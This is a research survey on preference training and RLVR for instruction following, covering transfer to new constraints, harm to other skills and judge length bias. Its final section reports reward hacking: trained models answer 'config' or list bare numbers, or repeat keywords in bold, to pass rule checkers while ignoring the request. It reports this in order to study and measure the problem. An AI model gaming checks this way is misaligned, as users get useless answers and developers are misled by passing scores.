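A model that already scores high on IFEval can still improve on IFBench. After training with CRPL on IFEval prompts, Qwen3-8B rose from 25.6 to 29.6 on IFBench, while its IFEval score stayed at about 89. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gained 8.4 points on IFBench from the IFBench training prompts, compared with 2.9 from the IFEval prompts. This suggests that the choice of rules matters, but Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly more from the IFEval prompts, so the IFBench prompts aren't consistently better.

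It also isn't clear which relation between the sets helps with new rules, because Li and colleagues report comparisons only for IFEval, where the model has practised every constraint type. Removing the disjoint variants lowered Qwen's score there from 90.7 to 82.9, and removing any other type of variant lowered it to between 84.3 and 85.9.

### The same rule with a different value

A model may handle new rules better and still fail when a familiar one changes slightly, as Dong and colleagues found with their cousin prompts. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 instructions altered by the CRPL method. Training on plain pairs raised the share that each model fully satisfied by 8.5 points, from 42.5% to 51.0% for Qwen and from 49.0% to 57.5% for Llama, though the same training had little effect on IFBench. AutoIF raised Qwen's score by only one point and Llama's by six.

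Plain pairs therefore helped with altered versions of familiar rules but not with new types of rule, while for Qwen, AutoIF helped with new types but not with altered versions. This is possibly because practice on a few rules teaches a model to apply those rules precisely, while practice on a wide range teaches it to recognise and attempt unfamiliar ones.

CRPL did best, with 56.5% for Qwen and 65.0% for Llama when it used IFEval prompts. It had an advantage, because its training pairs came from the procedure that produced the test. Li and colleagues also give Qwen's scores for each kind of alteration:

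| DPO pairs | Tighter | Looser | Partly overlapping | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Plain pass or fail | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| AutoIF | 51.2 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| CRPL | 68.8 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 68.8 |

Every score in this table is a multiple of 1.25 points, apart from rounding, which suggests about 80 responses in each column and a standard error of more than five points, so small differences mean little. CRPL gained between 8.7 and 17.6 points in all four columns. Plain pairs was the only other method to gain as much as ten points, and it did so only on the disjoint variants.

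Before training, Qwen met all the constraints on 71.2% of the original IFEval prompts but on only 58.8% of the looser variants. Loosening a rule can't make a passing answer fail, so the altered prompts must differ in some other way, perhaps because they come from harder originals. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for making tighter variants also appears under the headings for looser and disjoint ones. This may be a printing mistake, but if DeepSeek received those prompts, many variants are mislabelled.

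Some alterations add a rule instead of changing a value. For example, a requirement to reply in English has no stricter version, so the tightening prompt suggests adding a rule to use only lower-case letters. The test therefore mixes new values with new combinations of rules.

The paper's tables also give inconsistent scores on unaltered prompts. The main results give 74.1 on IFEval for both AutoIF and From Complex to Simple, but the comparison with altered prompts gives 84.1. The lower score is probably correct, because both tables show models meeting about 81% of individual constraints, and the share of prompts with every constraint met is rarely higher than the share of individual constraints met. Using 84.1 as the starting point would make AutoIF's drop when the rules change look much larger than it is.

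### What widened transfer under GRPO

Pyatkin and colleagues changed one feature of the training data at a time to find out which data helps most with new rules. All these runs used GRPO, usually starting from a Tülu 3 model already trained with SFT and general DPO.

They first varied the maximum number of constraints in each training prompt from one to six. Models trained with up to five or six did better on both tests than models trained with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Kim and colleagues found no such benefit with DPO, where training prompts with six constraints worked no better than those with four, and often worse. GRPO may benefit more from extra constraints because it compares many responses to each prompt and gives credit for each constraint met.

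The next experiment combined IFTrain's 29 constraint types with 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the IFBench score depended much less on that number. Training on a test's own constraints mainly improves the score on that test. Pyatkin and colleagues still conclude that training on a larger and more varied set of constraints helps models follow new ones.

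They also changed the values in familiar rules. A model trained on maximum lengths of 20 to 40 sentences consistently did worse on maximums of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that lower range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well as training on exactly those values, and often better. Developers can easily widen the range, since the checker already takes the value as an input.

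When Pyatkin and colleagues left whole categories of constraint out of training, the IFEval score fell most without length rules or keyword rules. Leaving out rules about capital letters or layout made almost no difference. The starting model already scored 94.2 on layout and 82.9 on capital letters, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length, so it had less to learn about layout. The result therefore does not show that the model learns layout from other rules.

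With the full training data, the Tülu model's IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Most of the gain came from the categories where it had been weakest. Its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on word rules and from 13.3 to 36.7 on sentence rules. Low scores on unfamiliar rules can improve a great deal without training on those exact rules, which is hard to explain if the scores were low only because the rules are difficult. However, a few of IFTrain's rules closely resemble IFBench's, so some of the gain comes from training on similar rules.

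Removing hard prompts may have eliminated much of that transfer. In the comparison with DPO, the GRPO runs used only prompts that had produced preference pairs, and these were mostly easy. From the same kind of starting model, GRPO reached 89.65 on IFEval, close to the 92.2 of the full run, but only 30.6 on IFBench. The runs may differ in length and in whether the scores are strict or loose, so the removal of hard prompts may not explain the whole gap. Still, the prompts that a strict pairing rule discards could be the ones from which a model learns to handle new rules.

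Reasoning before answering seems to help too, plausibly because the model can count letters or draft a sentence before committing to an answer. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to reason first, with up to 10,240 tokens per response. It scored 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the Tülu model, although its IFEval score was four points lower. Both models descend from the same base, but the Tülu model had been through SFT and DPO before GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

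The form of the conversation also matters. In some training data, the user gave the constraint only after receiving an answer and asked for a rewrite. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on this form alone, it scored 34.7 on ordinary IFBench prompts, compared with 45.9 after ordinary training. Again, different data worked best for new and familiar rules. Training on a mixture of both forms raised the score on IFBench's new rules to 54.8 but lowered the score on IFEval's familiar rules from 89.1 to 86.6.

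Pyatkin and colleagues didn't repeat any of these variations with DPO. The nearest DPO evidence is AutoIF's success on IFBench, which also suggests that varied rules help. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, show that a form of online DPO can learn well from the data Pyatkin and colleagues released. They sampled several responses from the model and paired two whenever one passed every check that the other passed and at least one more. This method excludes pairs in which each response passes a check the other fails, but it keeps partial successes, so a prompt can be useful even if no response meets all its constraints.

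Qwen3-4B-Instruct met every constraint on 27.1% of test prompts before training and on 61.0% after this version of DPO. GRPO reached 57.1% when it rewarded the fraction of checks passed and 56.4% when it rewarded only passing all of them. DPO also led on prompts with five constraints, with 25.2% against about 20% for GRPO. But the training and test prompts came from the same dataset and used the same types of constraint. Testing these models on IFBench would show whether DPO's advantage extends to new types.

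### Constraints on part of a response

IFEval and IFBench nearly always check constraints against the whole response. Users often want a constraint to apply to only part of it, such as a summary of under 50 words followed by a full explanation. A model that has learned to make every answer short would fail this request, even though it can count words.

In LIFT, Goldstein and colleagues test constraints that apply to a single section. A typical task gives a topic and an outline, then asks for one section in German that uses the word "tournament" at least three times. The checker receives only that section. The benchmark also has content requirements, which a judge model scores. Its "flat" tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response.

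Leading models scored lower on flat tasks, whose constraints apply to the whole response, than on section-level tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 on flat tasks and 0.96 on section-level ones, and Kimi K3 averaged 0.84 and 0.95. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one model still did significantly worse on the flat ones. Conflicts between constraints may explain some of the difference, because a flat task applies all its constraints to the same text and LIFT doesn't check that they are compatible.

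Goldstein and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either IFTrain or LIFT's own training set. The table gives the change from the starting model in points out of 100.

| Test | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT's benchmark | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set mainly improved the benchmark that resembles it. Training on IFTrain's rules barely helped with constraints on a section, although LIFT's benchmark also tests content, so the low score may partly reflect neglected content. Training on LIFT barely improved IFBench scores. It avoided the small losses on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, but its gains there were less than one point, which is too small to count as transfer.

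Whether the 16-point gain on IFBench reflects transfer to new constraints also depends on how one defines a held-out constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues treat IFBench as a test of new rules for models trained on IFTrain. Goldstein and colleagues classify it as in-distribution for those models, meaning the test resembles the training data, because IFTrain imitates the style of IFBench's constraints. Both descriptions are reasonable, since most of the exact rules are new but the model has trained on short prompts with similar lexical and formatting rules. It also doesn't have to identify which part of the answer a rule covers.

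Transfer was much better when only the scope of the constraints changed. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on section-level tasks, flat tasks or a mixture of the two. Training on section-level tasks alone raised the flat-task score from 0.604 to 0.805, about two thirds of the gain from the mixture, which raised it to 0.896. Training on flat tasks alone raised the section-level score from 0.691 to 0.798, just under half of the gain from the mixture, which raised it to 0.919. Both kinds of task used the same constraint types, so the model had to learn only where to apply them. No comparable experiment exists for DPO, but a developer could use the same checkers to build pairs that favour a response applying a rule to the right section over one applying it elsewhere.

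## Whether the gains reach general helpfulness

Papers on constraint training often report that a model kept or improved its general abilities. This can mean that training didn't harm other skills, such as mathematics and coding. It can also mean that the model got better at soft constraints, such as writing in a given style, or that it gives better answers to open requests, like the bare question about the first ice rink. Each claim needs its own test, because a model's GSM8K score may hold steady while its answers to everyday questions become too short to be useful.

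### Harm to other skills

In 2024, Dong and colleagues, who built AutoIF, checked for harm to other abilities using MMLU, GSM8K, C-Eval (a multiple-choice exam in Chinese) and HumanEval (which asks for short computer programs). In the table, Qwen2-7B was trained on AutoIF data generated by Qwen2-72B, while each of the larger models was trained on data it had generated itself.

| Model and training | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
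|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74.4 | 64.4 | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| SFT on ShareGPT conversations | 70.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 52.4 |
| SFT on AutoIF data | 73.9 | 64.4 | 74.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 83.8 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| Online DPO with AutoIF | 84.9 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 60.2 | 80.5 | 92.6 | 78.7 |
| Online DPO with AutoIF | 61.6 | 80.7 | 92.7 | 78.7 |

AutoIF did no visible harm to these benchmark scores. The largest drop was half a point, on C-Eval, and most scores rose slightly. Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, raised Qwen2-7B's HumanEval score from 58.3 after SFT to 59.5, a gain of about two problems.

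Dong and colleagues credit the ShareGPT data in their pipeline for protecting these skills. Their own results cast doubt on this, because SFT on ShareGPT conversations lowered all four scores, GSM8K by almost 12 points. The quality of the answers is a more likely explanation, since AutoIF takes only the requests from ShareGPT and has a strong model write new answers.

Some of the larger gains in the paper have little to do with constraints. Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score rose from 0.6 to 38.2 after SFT on AutoIF data, but SFT on ShareGPT alone raised it to 38.1. The base model had learned only to predict text, and almost any set of conversations would have taught it to answer questions.

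Plain DPO did less well in a later study by a different group from the one behind MuSC. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses contradictory pairs, in which each response meets a constraint that the other breaks. For example, if an instruction has six constraints, A to F, the chosen response might meet A, B, C and D, while the rejected one meets D, E and F.

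Reverse preference optimisation (RPO) reverses constraints E and F in the instruction, for example by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words". The chosen response then meets all six constraints, and the rejected one meets only D. RPO also subtracts a small amount from the DPO margin for every constraint on which the two responses differ, so the model has to separate them further when they differ on more constraints.

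GPT-4o-mini decided which constraints each response met, so these pairs are not rule-verified. The constraints came from system prompts, standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. On SysBench, which tests how well models follow such prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 52.1 before training, 62.5 after DPO and 67.1 after RPO. The next table gives the checks on general ability. AlignBench is a Chinese-language test of general helpfulness in which a judge model scores answers out of 10.

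| Model | Training | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlignBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 87.49 | 68.29 | 5.34 |
| | SFT | 86.13 | 68.90 | 4.98 |
| | DPO | 84.31 | 67.07 | 5.18 |
| | RPO | 88.10 | 68.20 | 5.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | None | 94.92 | 81.71 | 6.15 |
| | SFT | 95.68 | 81.71 | 5.89 |
| | DPO | 95.45 | 79.88 | 5.92 |
| | RPO | 95.60 | 79.88 | 6.23 |

DPO lowered the smaller model's GSM8K score by 3.2 points, or about 42 of the test's 1,319 questions. The larger model's score did not fall, and HumanEval results changed by three problems at most. RPO avoided the loss on GSM8K, which suggests that contradictory pairs caused some of it. However, Huang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for DPO as for SFT, whereas Kim and colleagues used a lower rate for DPO than for SFT. DPO with a lower learning rate might also have avoided the loss.

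The source of the chosen responses also matters. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.9-billion-parameter chatbot from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They used DPO partly to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. When people had written the chosen refusals, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. These side effects disappeared when the model had written the refusals itself, prompted by a system message.

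The model gave the human-written refusals a low probability, so DPO had to change the model more to make them likely. Pairs sampled from the model being trained should carry less of this risk, but they don't remove it. In the RPO study, Llama-3.1-8B trained on responses it had written itself and still got worse at GSM8K under plain DPO.

### Soft constraints

Dong and colleagues argue that training on checkable instructions also helps with instructions that code can't check. Their evidence comes from FollowBench, which includes soft constraints. The table shows Qwen2-7B's scores after each stage of training, with AutoIF data from two models. IFEval scores use the loose criterion and give the share of prompts where every instruction was followed, while FollowBench scores give the share of individual constraints met.

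| Training | IFEval, Qwen2-72B data | FollowBench, Qwen2-72B data | IFEval, GPT-4 data | FollowBench, GPT-4 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 52.3 | 43.6 | 52.3 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 55.1 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 44.7 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 46.6 | 56.6 | 59.5 | 55.7 |

Scores on IFEval and FollowBench don't always rise together. With GPT-4's data, offline DPO added 6.4 points on IFEval but lost 0.7 on FollowBench, so better rule-following is not enough to improve the FollowBench score. With Qwen2-72B's data, online DPO added only 2.1 points to the SFT score on IFEval but 3.3 on FollowBench. The model with the highest FollowBench score was 13 points behind the best model on IFEval.

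The larger models provide better evidence of transfer. Online DPO raised FollowBench scores by 4.6 points for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and 5.6 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, neither of which had a stronger teacher to imitate. Both models gained only about two points on loose prompt-level IFEval.

AutoIF filters its data by a language model's match scores as well as by checkers. FollowBench also includes format rules, and Dong and colleagues don't report scores by category, so the gains may not come from soft constraints. Plain pass-or-fail pairs lowered FollowBench scores in the CRPL experiments, so whether preference pairs help seems to depend on how developers build them.

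### Open requests

None of AutoIF's six benchmarks consists of ordinary open requests. AlignBench, used in the RPO study, comes closer, though it also includes mathematics and reasoning. On its ten-point scale, plain DPO lowered the score by 0.16 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.23 for the larger one, while RPO left the smaller model's score almost unchanged and raised the larger model's by 0.08. These changes are small, and they provide no evidence that learning to satisfy constraints improves answers to other requests.

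The results from Tülu 3's training stages seem to suggest the opposite. *Tulu 3* reports scores for three model sizes after SFT and then after DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Model size | IFEval, SFT | IFEval, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SFT | AlpacaEval 2, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 72.8 | 81.1 | 12.4 | 33.5 |
| 70 billion | 82.1 | 82.6 | 26.3 | 49.6 |
| 405 billion | 82.4 | 85.0 | 30.4 | 49.8 |

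For the smallest model, constraint satisfaction and answers to open requests improved together. The DPO data mixed constraints with general preferences, so these results don't show whether one improvement helped the other. Of the model's 271,409 pairs, about 96,000 (35%) came from prompts chosen or written for their constraints. The rest came from general sources such as UltraFeedback and WildChat.

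Most of the constraint pairs didn't depend on a checker either. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the response with the highest average became the chosen one. Training on a prompt with a word limit therefore also taught the model to favour responses that GPT-4o rated as more helpful and truthful.

The two gains are easier to tell apart in the 70-billion-parameter model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 23.3 points while its IFEval score rose by only 0.5, so responses to open requests can improve a great deal with almost no change in how well a model satisfies constraints. Pan and colleagues saw a similar rise in win rate when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback alone. Training on general preferences can therefore account for the whole AlpacaEval gain in Tülu 3.

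The Tülu team also tested its constraint data separately, by adding different sets of pairs to a baseline mixture and training the 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version. For one set, they attached IFEval's constraints to existing requests, had GPT-4o rate the responses, and kept only the pairs whose chosen response passed the checkers. This left about 26,000 of more than 66,000 pairs. These pairs are close to rule-verified, but nobody checked whether the rejected responses failed the constraints.

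Adding these checker-filtered pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all the tests. Another set, built without a checker, raised the IFEval score much more, with minimal harm to the average. For each of its nearly 20,000 pairs, GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in the prompt, and the answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response. Combining the two sets gave the best IFEval score but a slightly lower average, and the team left the checker-filtered set out of the final mixture.

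*Tulu 3* discusses this ablation in terms of IFEval and the average, not AlpacaEval 2. The average covers 12 tests, so a fall of five points on AlpacaEval 2 would lower it by only 0.4. The checker-filtered pairs raised the IFEval score by a point but the average still fell, so the other 11 tests must have lost more than a point in total. It is unclear whether any of that loss was on open requests.

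The Index report breaks the effect of DPO down by task. Li and colleagues used more than 100,000 pairs aimed at writing, instruction following and safety. They scored the model on about 300 prompts of their own, out of three points per answer. The writing score rose most, from 2.469 to 2.593. Scores rose by 0.040 on open questions, 0.035 on instruction following and 0.012 on mathematics, but fell by 0.095 on knowledge.

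Li and colleagues conclude that preference learning helps most on tasks where it is easy to pick the better of two answers but hard to list what a good answer must contain. DPO would then be poorly suited to rules that a program can check, although they also name length control as one of its successes. A simpler explanation is that the model was trained directly on writing, using pairs labelled by a reward model. The constraint pairs were a separate, hand-made set, and no run used them alone.

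The test is also small, with about 60 prompts per category, so the loss on knowledge is roughly six points out of a possible 180. The report calls knowledge "essentially unchanged", but by the same standard only the gain in writing is large enough to count as a change.

### Checklists that include more than rules

The strongest case for broad gains comes from DPO with a richer signal than a checker alone. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) turned 130,000 user requests from WildChat into checklists of yes-or-no questions. For each request, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100.

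A judge model scores each response on every item from 0 to 100, and the pipeline averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. The judge model also writes a checking program for an item if it is highly confident that code can test it exactly. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the item's score is the average of the program's verdict and the judge's score. The total is

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

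where *s* is the score for an item and *w* is its weight.

Suppose the checklist for the ice-rink question gives equal weight to staying within 50 words and answering correctly. A correct answer of 55 words gets 0 for length from the program but 80 from the judge, which counts words poorly, so its average for length is 40. With 95 for correctness, its total score is 67.5. A 40-word answer that names the wrong person gets 100 for length and 5 for correctness, for a total of 52.5. The correct answer therefore becomes the chosen response, although the program alone would have rejected it.

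The programs need this correction. For example, one instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and a response mixed fragments of several languages. The program for "Is the generated text in Spanish?" gave it 100, while the judge gave it 0.

Checklists can fail too. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added an item to every checklist. Under this item, the response must directly address the request, stay on topic and use a suitable tone.

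They sampled two responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one item, and trained the same model on them with DPO. The table compares this with other ways to choose the preferred response, and with SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. In InFoBench, a judge checks each response against every requirement in the instruction. Arena-Hard uses difficult real requests and compares each answer with one from GPT-4. In the table, Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for style and AlpacaEval scores for length.

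| Training | IFEval, strict | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 64.1 | 69.9 | 73.5 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| DPO, judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| DPO, checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

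Only the checklist version improved on all five benchmarks. Its gains on FollowBench, InFoBench and Arena-Hard are substantial, but those on IFEval and AlpacaEval are weaker. The strict IFEval score rose by 0.1 points, equivalent to less than one prompt. The loose score rose by 2.3 points, so most of the gain came from responses that still fail the strict check. The gain of 0.9 on AlpacaEval could easily be chance.

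The Skywork reward model, which predicts general human preferences, produced larger gains on both tests of open requests. But it also lowered the trained model's strict score on IFEval, which measures how well a model satisfies constraints, by 4.5 points.

Viswanathan and colleagues also ran DPO with the programs' scores alone, which raised the FollowBench average from 71.4 to 73.6. Style rose from 87.3 to 90.7 and situation from 78.1 to 81.8, while content fell from 60.0 to 59.2. This is the best sign so far that pairs labelled by code can help with soft constraints. However, judging by the scores, there were only about 150 style prompts and 110 situation prompts, so the gains amount to about five and four responses respectively. The programs also go beyond the kinds of rule in IFEval and test parts of real requests, such as the language of a translation.

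The judge and programs together did much better on content, at 66.4, than either did alone. In a second experiment, which started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the programs did harm:

| Training of the base model | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 24.1 | 9.4 |
| DPO, judge and programs | 51.7 | 21.6 | 10.5 |
| DPO, judge only | 55.3 | 27.1 | 13.9 |

Removing the programs improved all three scores, including both for open requests. The method for selecting pairs may be responsible. A program can score only 0 or 100, so its scores often differ widely on one item, and the pipeline keeps pairs with large differences. The training set would then over-represent rule failures. The programs also weren't checked with the unit tests or back-translation that AutoIF uses, so more of them may have been wrong. The paper doesn't report this comparison on open requests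 for the instruction-tuned model, where the programs may be less harmful.

### Judges and length

Every score for open requests depends on a judge, and judges tend to prefer long answers. The checklist experiments show how much this preference affects scores, because they include AlpacaEval results with and without the correction for length.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Change in raw win rate | Change in length-controlled win rate |
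|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's answers | +2.6 | −2.9 |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | +11.3 | +5.3 |
| DPO, checklist | +2.7 | +0.9 |

The correction turns SFT's apparent gain into a loss and removes about half of the reward model's gain and two thirds of the checklist's. On Arena-Hard, however, adjusting for length and formatting raised the checklist's gain from 3.3 to 5.6 points.

Training on rule-verified pairs could raise or lower the win rate through this bias. A model that learns to be brief from maximum-length rules would have a lower raw win rate even if its answers were just as accurate, while minimum-length rules could raise the win rate by encouraging padding. Length control helps in both cases, but it can't restore useful detail that a shorter answer leaves out. It also becomes less reliable if nearly all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, because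 the regression then has few answers of similar length to compare.

Developers can also address length during training. The Tülu team chose length-normalised DPO partly to counter the preference for long answers. In a test on UltraFeedback, the average score across all benchmarks was 55.7 before DPO, 55.2 after standard DPO and 57.3 after the best length-normalised run. The comparison favours length-normalised DPO because the team tried several settings for it but reports only one for standard DPO.

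Some of the improvement may also reflect the preferences of OpenAI's models, since GPT-4o labelled the Tülu 3 pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. The Tülu team built a second test, HREF, which covers 11 kinds of task, such as summarising and brainstorming, and uses human-written reference answers for most of them. Tülu 3 8B beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 by 34.5 to 24.2 but lost on HREF by 32.7 to 38.5. HREF may also be biased, since its main judge is a Llama model. A gain on open requests is more convincing when judges from different developers agree on it.

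### The missing experiment

None of these papers reports the direct test, which would be to train a model with DPO on rule-verified pairs alone and then score it on requests without constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues came close by running DPO on checked pairs, but they scored those models only on IFEval and IFBench. They did report AlpacaEval 2 for their GRPO models, and the score fell. That result doesn't show what DPO would do, because DPO learns from fixed responses and may change a model less.

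MuSC's small gain on AlpacaEval 2 hints that constraint pairs can be harmless or even useful, but no checker had verified those pairs.

A good version of the experiment would start from an SFT model and sample both responses in every pair from it, so that DPO couldn't gain by imitating a stronger model. The prompts would need to set maximum and minimum lengths equally often. A second run could use a general reward model to label the same pairs, which would show how much of any gain or loss comes from the checker's labels.

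The test should include the same requests with and without their constraints, to show whether answers get worse everywhere or only when the model has a rule to follow. It would also need several training runs. With 805 prompts, the standard error of an AlpacaEval win rate can reach 1.8 points, so a real loss of two or three points might not be detectable from one run. Repeated DPO runs should be affordable.

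## Signs that a model satisfies the checker instead of the user

Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request from IFBench without its constraint, and the model replied with a full explanation. Three judge models gave this answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the request included the constraint to use exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the average fell to 2.00. The second response passed the checker, which only counts the numbers.

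Pyatkin and colleagues give a longer example from their work with GRPO. A flower shop wants to know how far to cut the price of a pot to maximise its daily profit. The response must also contain at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview", and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeated these five words in bold, over and over, and didn't attempt the calculation.

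Showing that training on a checker's verdicts caused a problem requires comparing the same model before and after training, since one bad response could have other causes. The clearest comparisons of this kind use RLVR rather than DPO.

### What changes under RLVR

Yoon's group used GRPO to train models in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking mode (reasoning before answering), and a Tülu 3 8B model that had already been through DPO. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. The table gives results on IFBench, and its lower four rows are for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking.

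| Measure | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, average of five settings | 26.98 | 44.93 |
| Response quality, average of five settings | 4.51 | 2.96 |
| Constraint satisfaction, Qwen3-1.7B | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Response length in tokens, Qwen3-1.7B | 485 | 152 |
| Log-likelihood per token given the request alone, Qwen3-1.7B | −1.50 | −5.91 |

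Response quality fell in all five settings while constraint satisfaction rose. Quality fell most for rules about individual words, such as a ban on repeating any word too often. The models had been worst at these rules before training and improved most on them, but their responses also became much shorter.

A model can obey many such rules simply by giving a short answer. In one IFBench prompt, the user asks what a Python function does and forbids using any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences and passed. After training, it answered only "config", which also passes because it is a single word. In another prompt, the user asks for definitions of four musical terms in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The trained model listed the terms with the right marks but didn't define any of them.

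A minimum length rules out this shortcut, but a model can then pad its response with keywords, as in the flower-shop answer. A sudden increase or decrease in length is therefore a warning sign.

The log-likelihood in the last row of the table comes from Yoon and colleagues' explanation of why quality falls. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response *y*, given a request *x* and a constraint *c*, is

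p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The first factor is the probability that the response meets the constraint, which the checker measures. The second factor is how likely the response would be if the user had sent only the request, and the checker's reward doesn't include it. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

Yoon's group estimated the second factor with the frozen starting model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability fell by 4.41 per token, which makes a typical token about 82 times less likely. The trained model was writing responses that the original model would almost never have given to the same request. An unlikely response can still be a good one. For example, a text in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet would be very unlikely, however well it answered the question. But likelihood takes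 little compute to measure, and it can help a developer choose which responses to read.

The damage also appeared on tests that the checkers didn't cover. GRPO improved scores in only 14 of 45 comparisons, which covered nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench in each of the five settings. The table shows two ComplexBench measures, one for how useful and factual the answer is and one for its format and length.

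| Setting | Usefulness, before | Usefulness, after | Format, before | Format, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.09 | 40.93 | 50.70 | 50.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.86 | 50.91 | 51.47 | 55.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.31 | 52.64 | 55.59 | 55.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.27 | 62.60 | 57.72 | 63.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.89 | 49.99 | 51.43 | 55.35 |

Usefulness fell in all five settings, while format, which most resembles the training constraints, improved in four. A benchmark that averages the two could hide the loss. Thinking models accounted for 18 of the 45 comparisons but nine of the 14 improvements, perhaps because they can work out how to meet a rule before they start the answer. But thinking didn't prevent the fall in quality on IFBench.

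Pyatkin and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in 2025. They removed the constraints from IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 score how well each response answered the rest of the prompt. Responses scored lower after GRPO than before it on both tests.

They also tested their Tülu model on open requests. The GRPO run that raised its IFBench score by 19 points lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.5 to 21.3. They describe this as slight harm, though the win rate fell by more than a third. The usual benchmarks for other skills would not have shown the drop, since GSM8K fell only from 84.3 to 83.2 and MMLU from 68.7 to 66.4.

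### How much quality a constraint has to cost

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Nobody can write the best possible summary using only words with a prime number of letters, and a user who sets such a rule presumably accepts a worse summary. A model that starts to obey the rule will score lower on quality even if it isn't gaming the checker. This could also explain why, among the leading models Yoon's group tested, those with the highest constraint satisfaction lost the most quality when a constraint was added.

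This objection can be tested on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, because both scores then include any loss of quality caused by the constraint itself. Yoon and colleagues found that quality still fell by 1.26 points in this group, averaged over the five settings. The "config" answer is in this group, because the earlier explanation had already obeyed the rule. Where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points. Obeying the rule may explain part of the 0.79-point difference between the groups, but the prompts in the second group are also harder.

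The first group is fairly small, with at most about 80 prompts per setting, because the models passed about 27% of the 300 prompts before training. These prompts mostly had easier rules. If anything, this makes the loss more worrying, since the model could already meet the constraints before training.

A second reason to doubt the objection is that AlpacaEval 2 has almost no constraints of this kind, so following them doesn't explain why a model answers its requests worse after training. Yoon's group also tested a modified reward that takes the request into account. With it, quality fell by only 0.28 points on prompts where a failure became a pass. This reward turned fewer failures into passes, so those prompts were probably easier, but the result suggests that many of these constraints reduce quality only slightly when the model still tries to answer.

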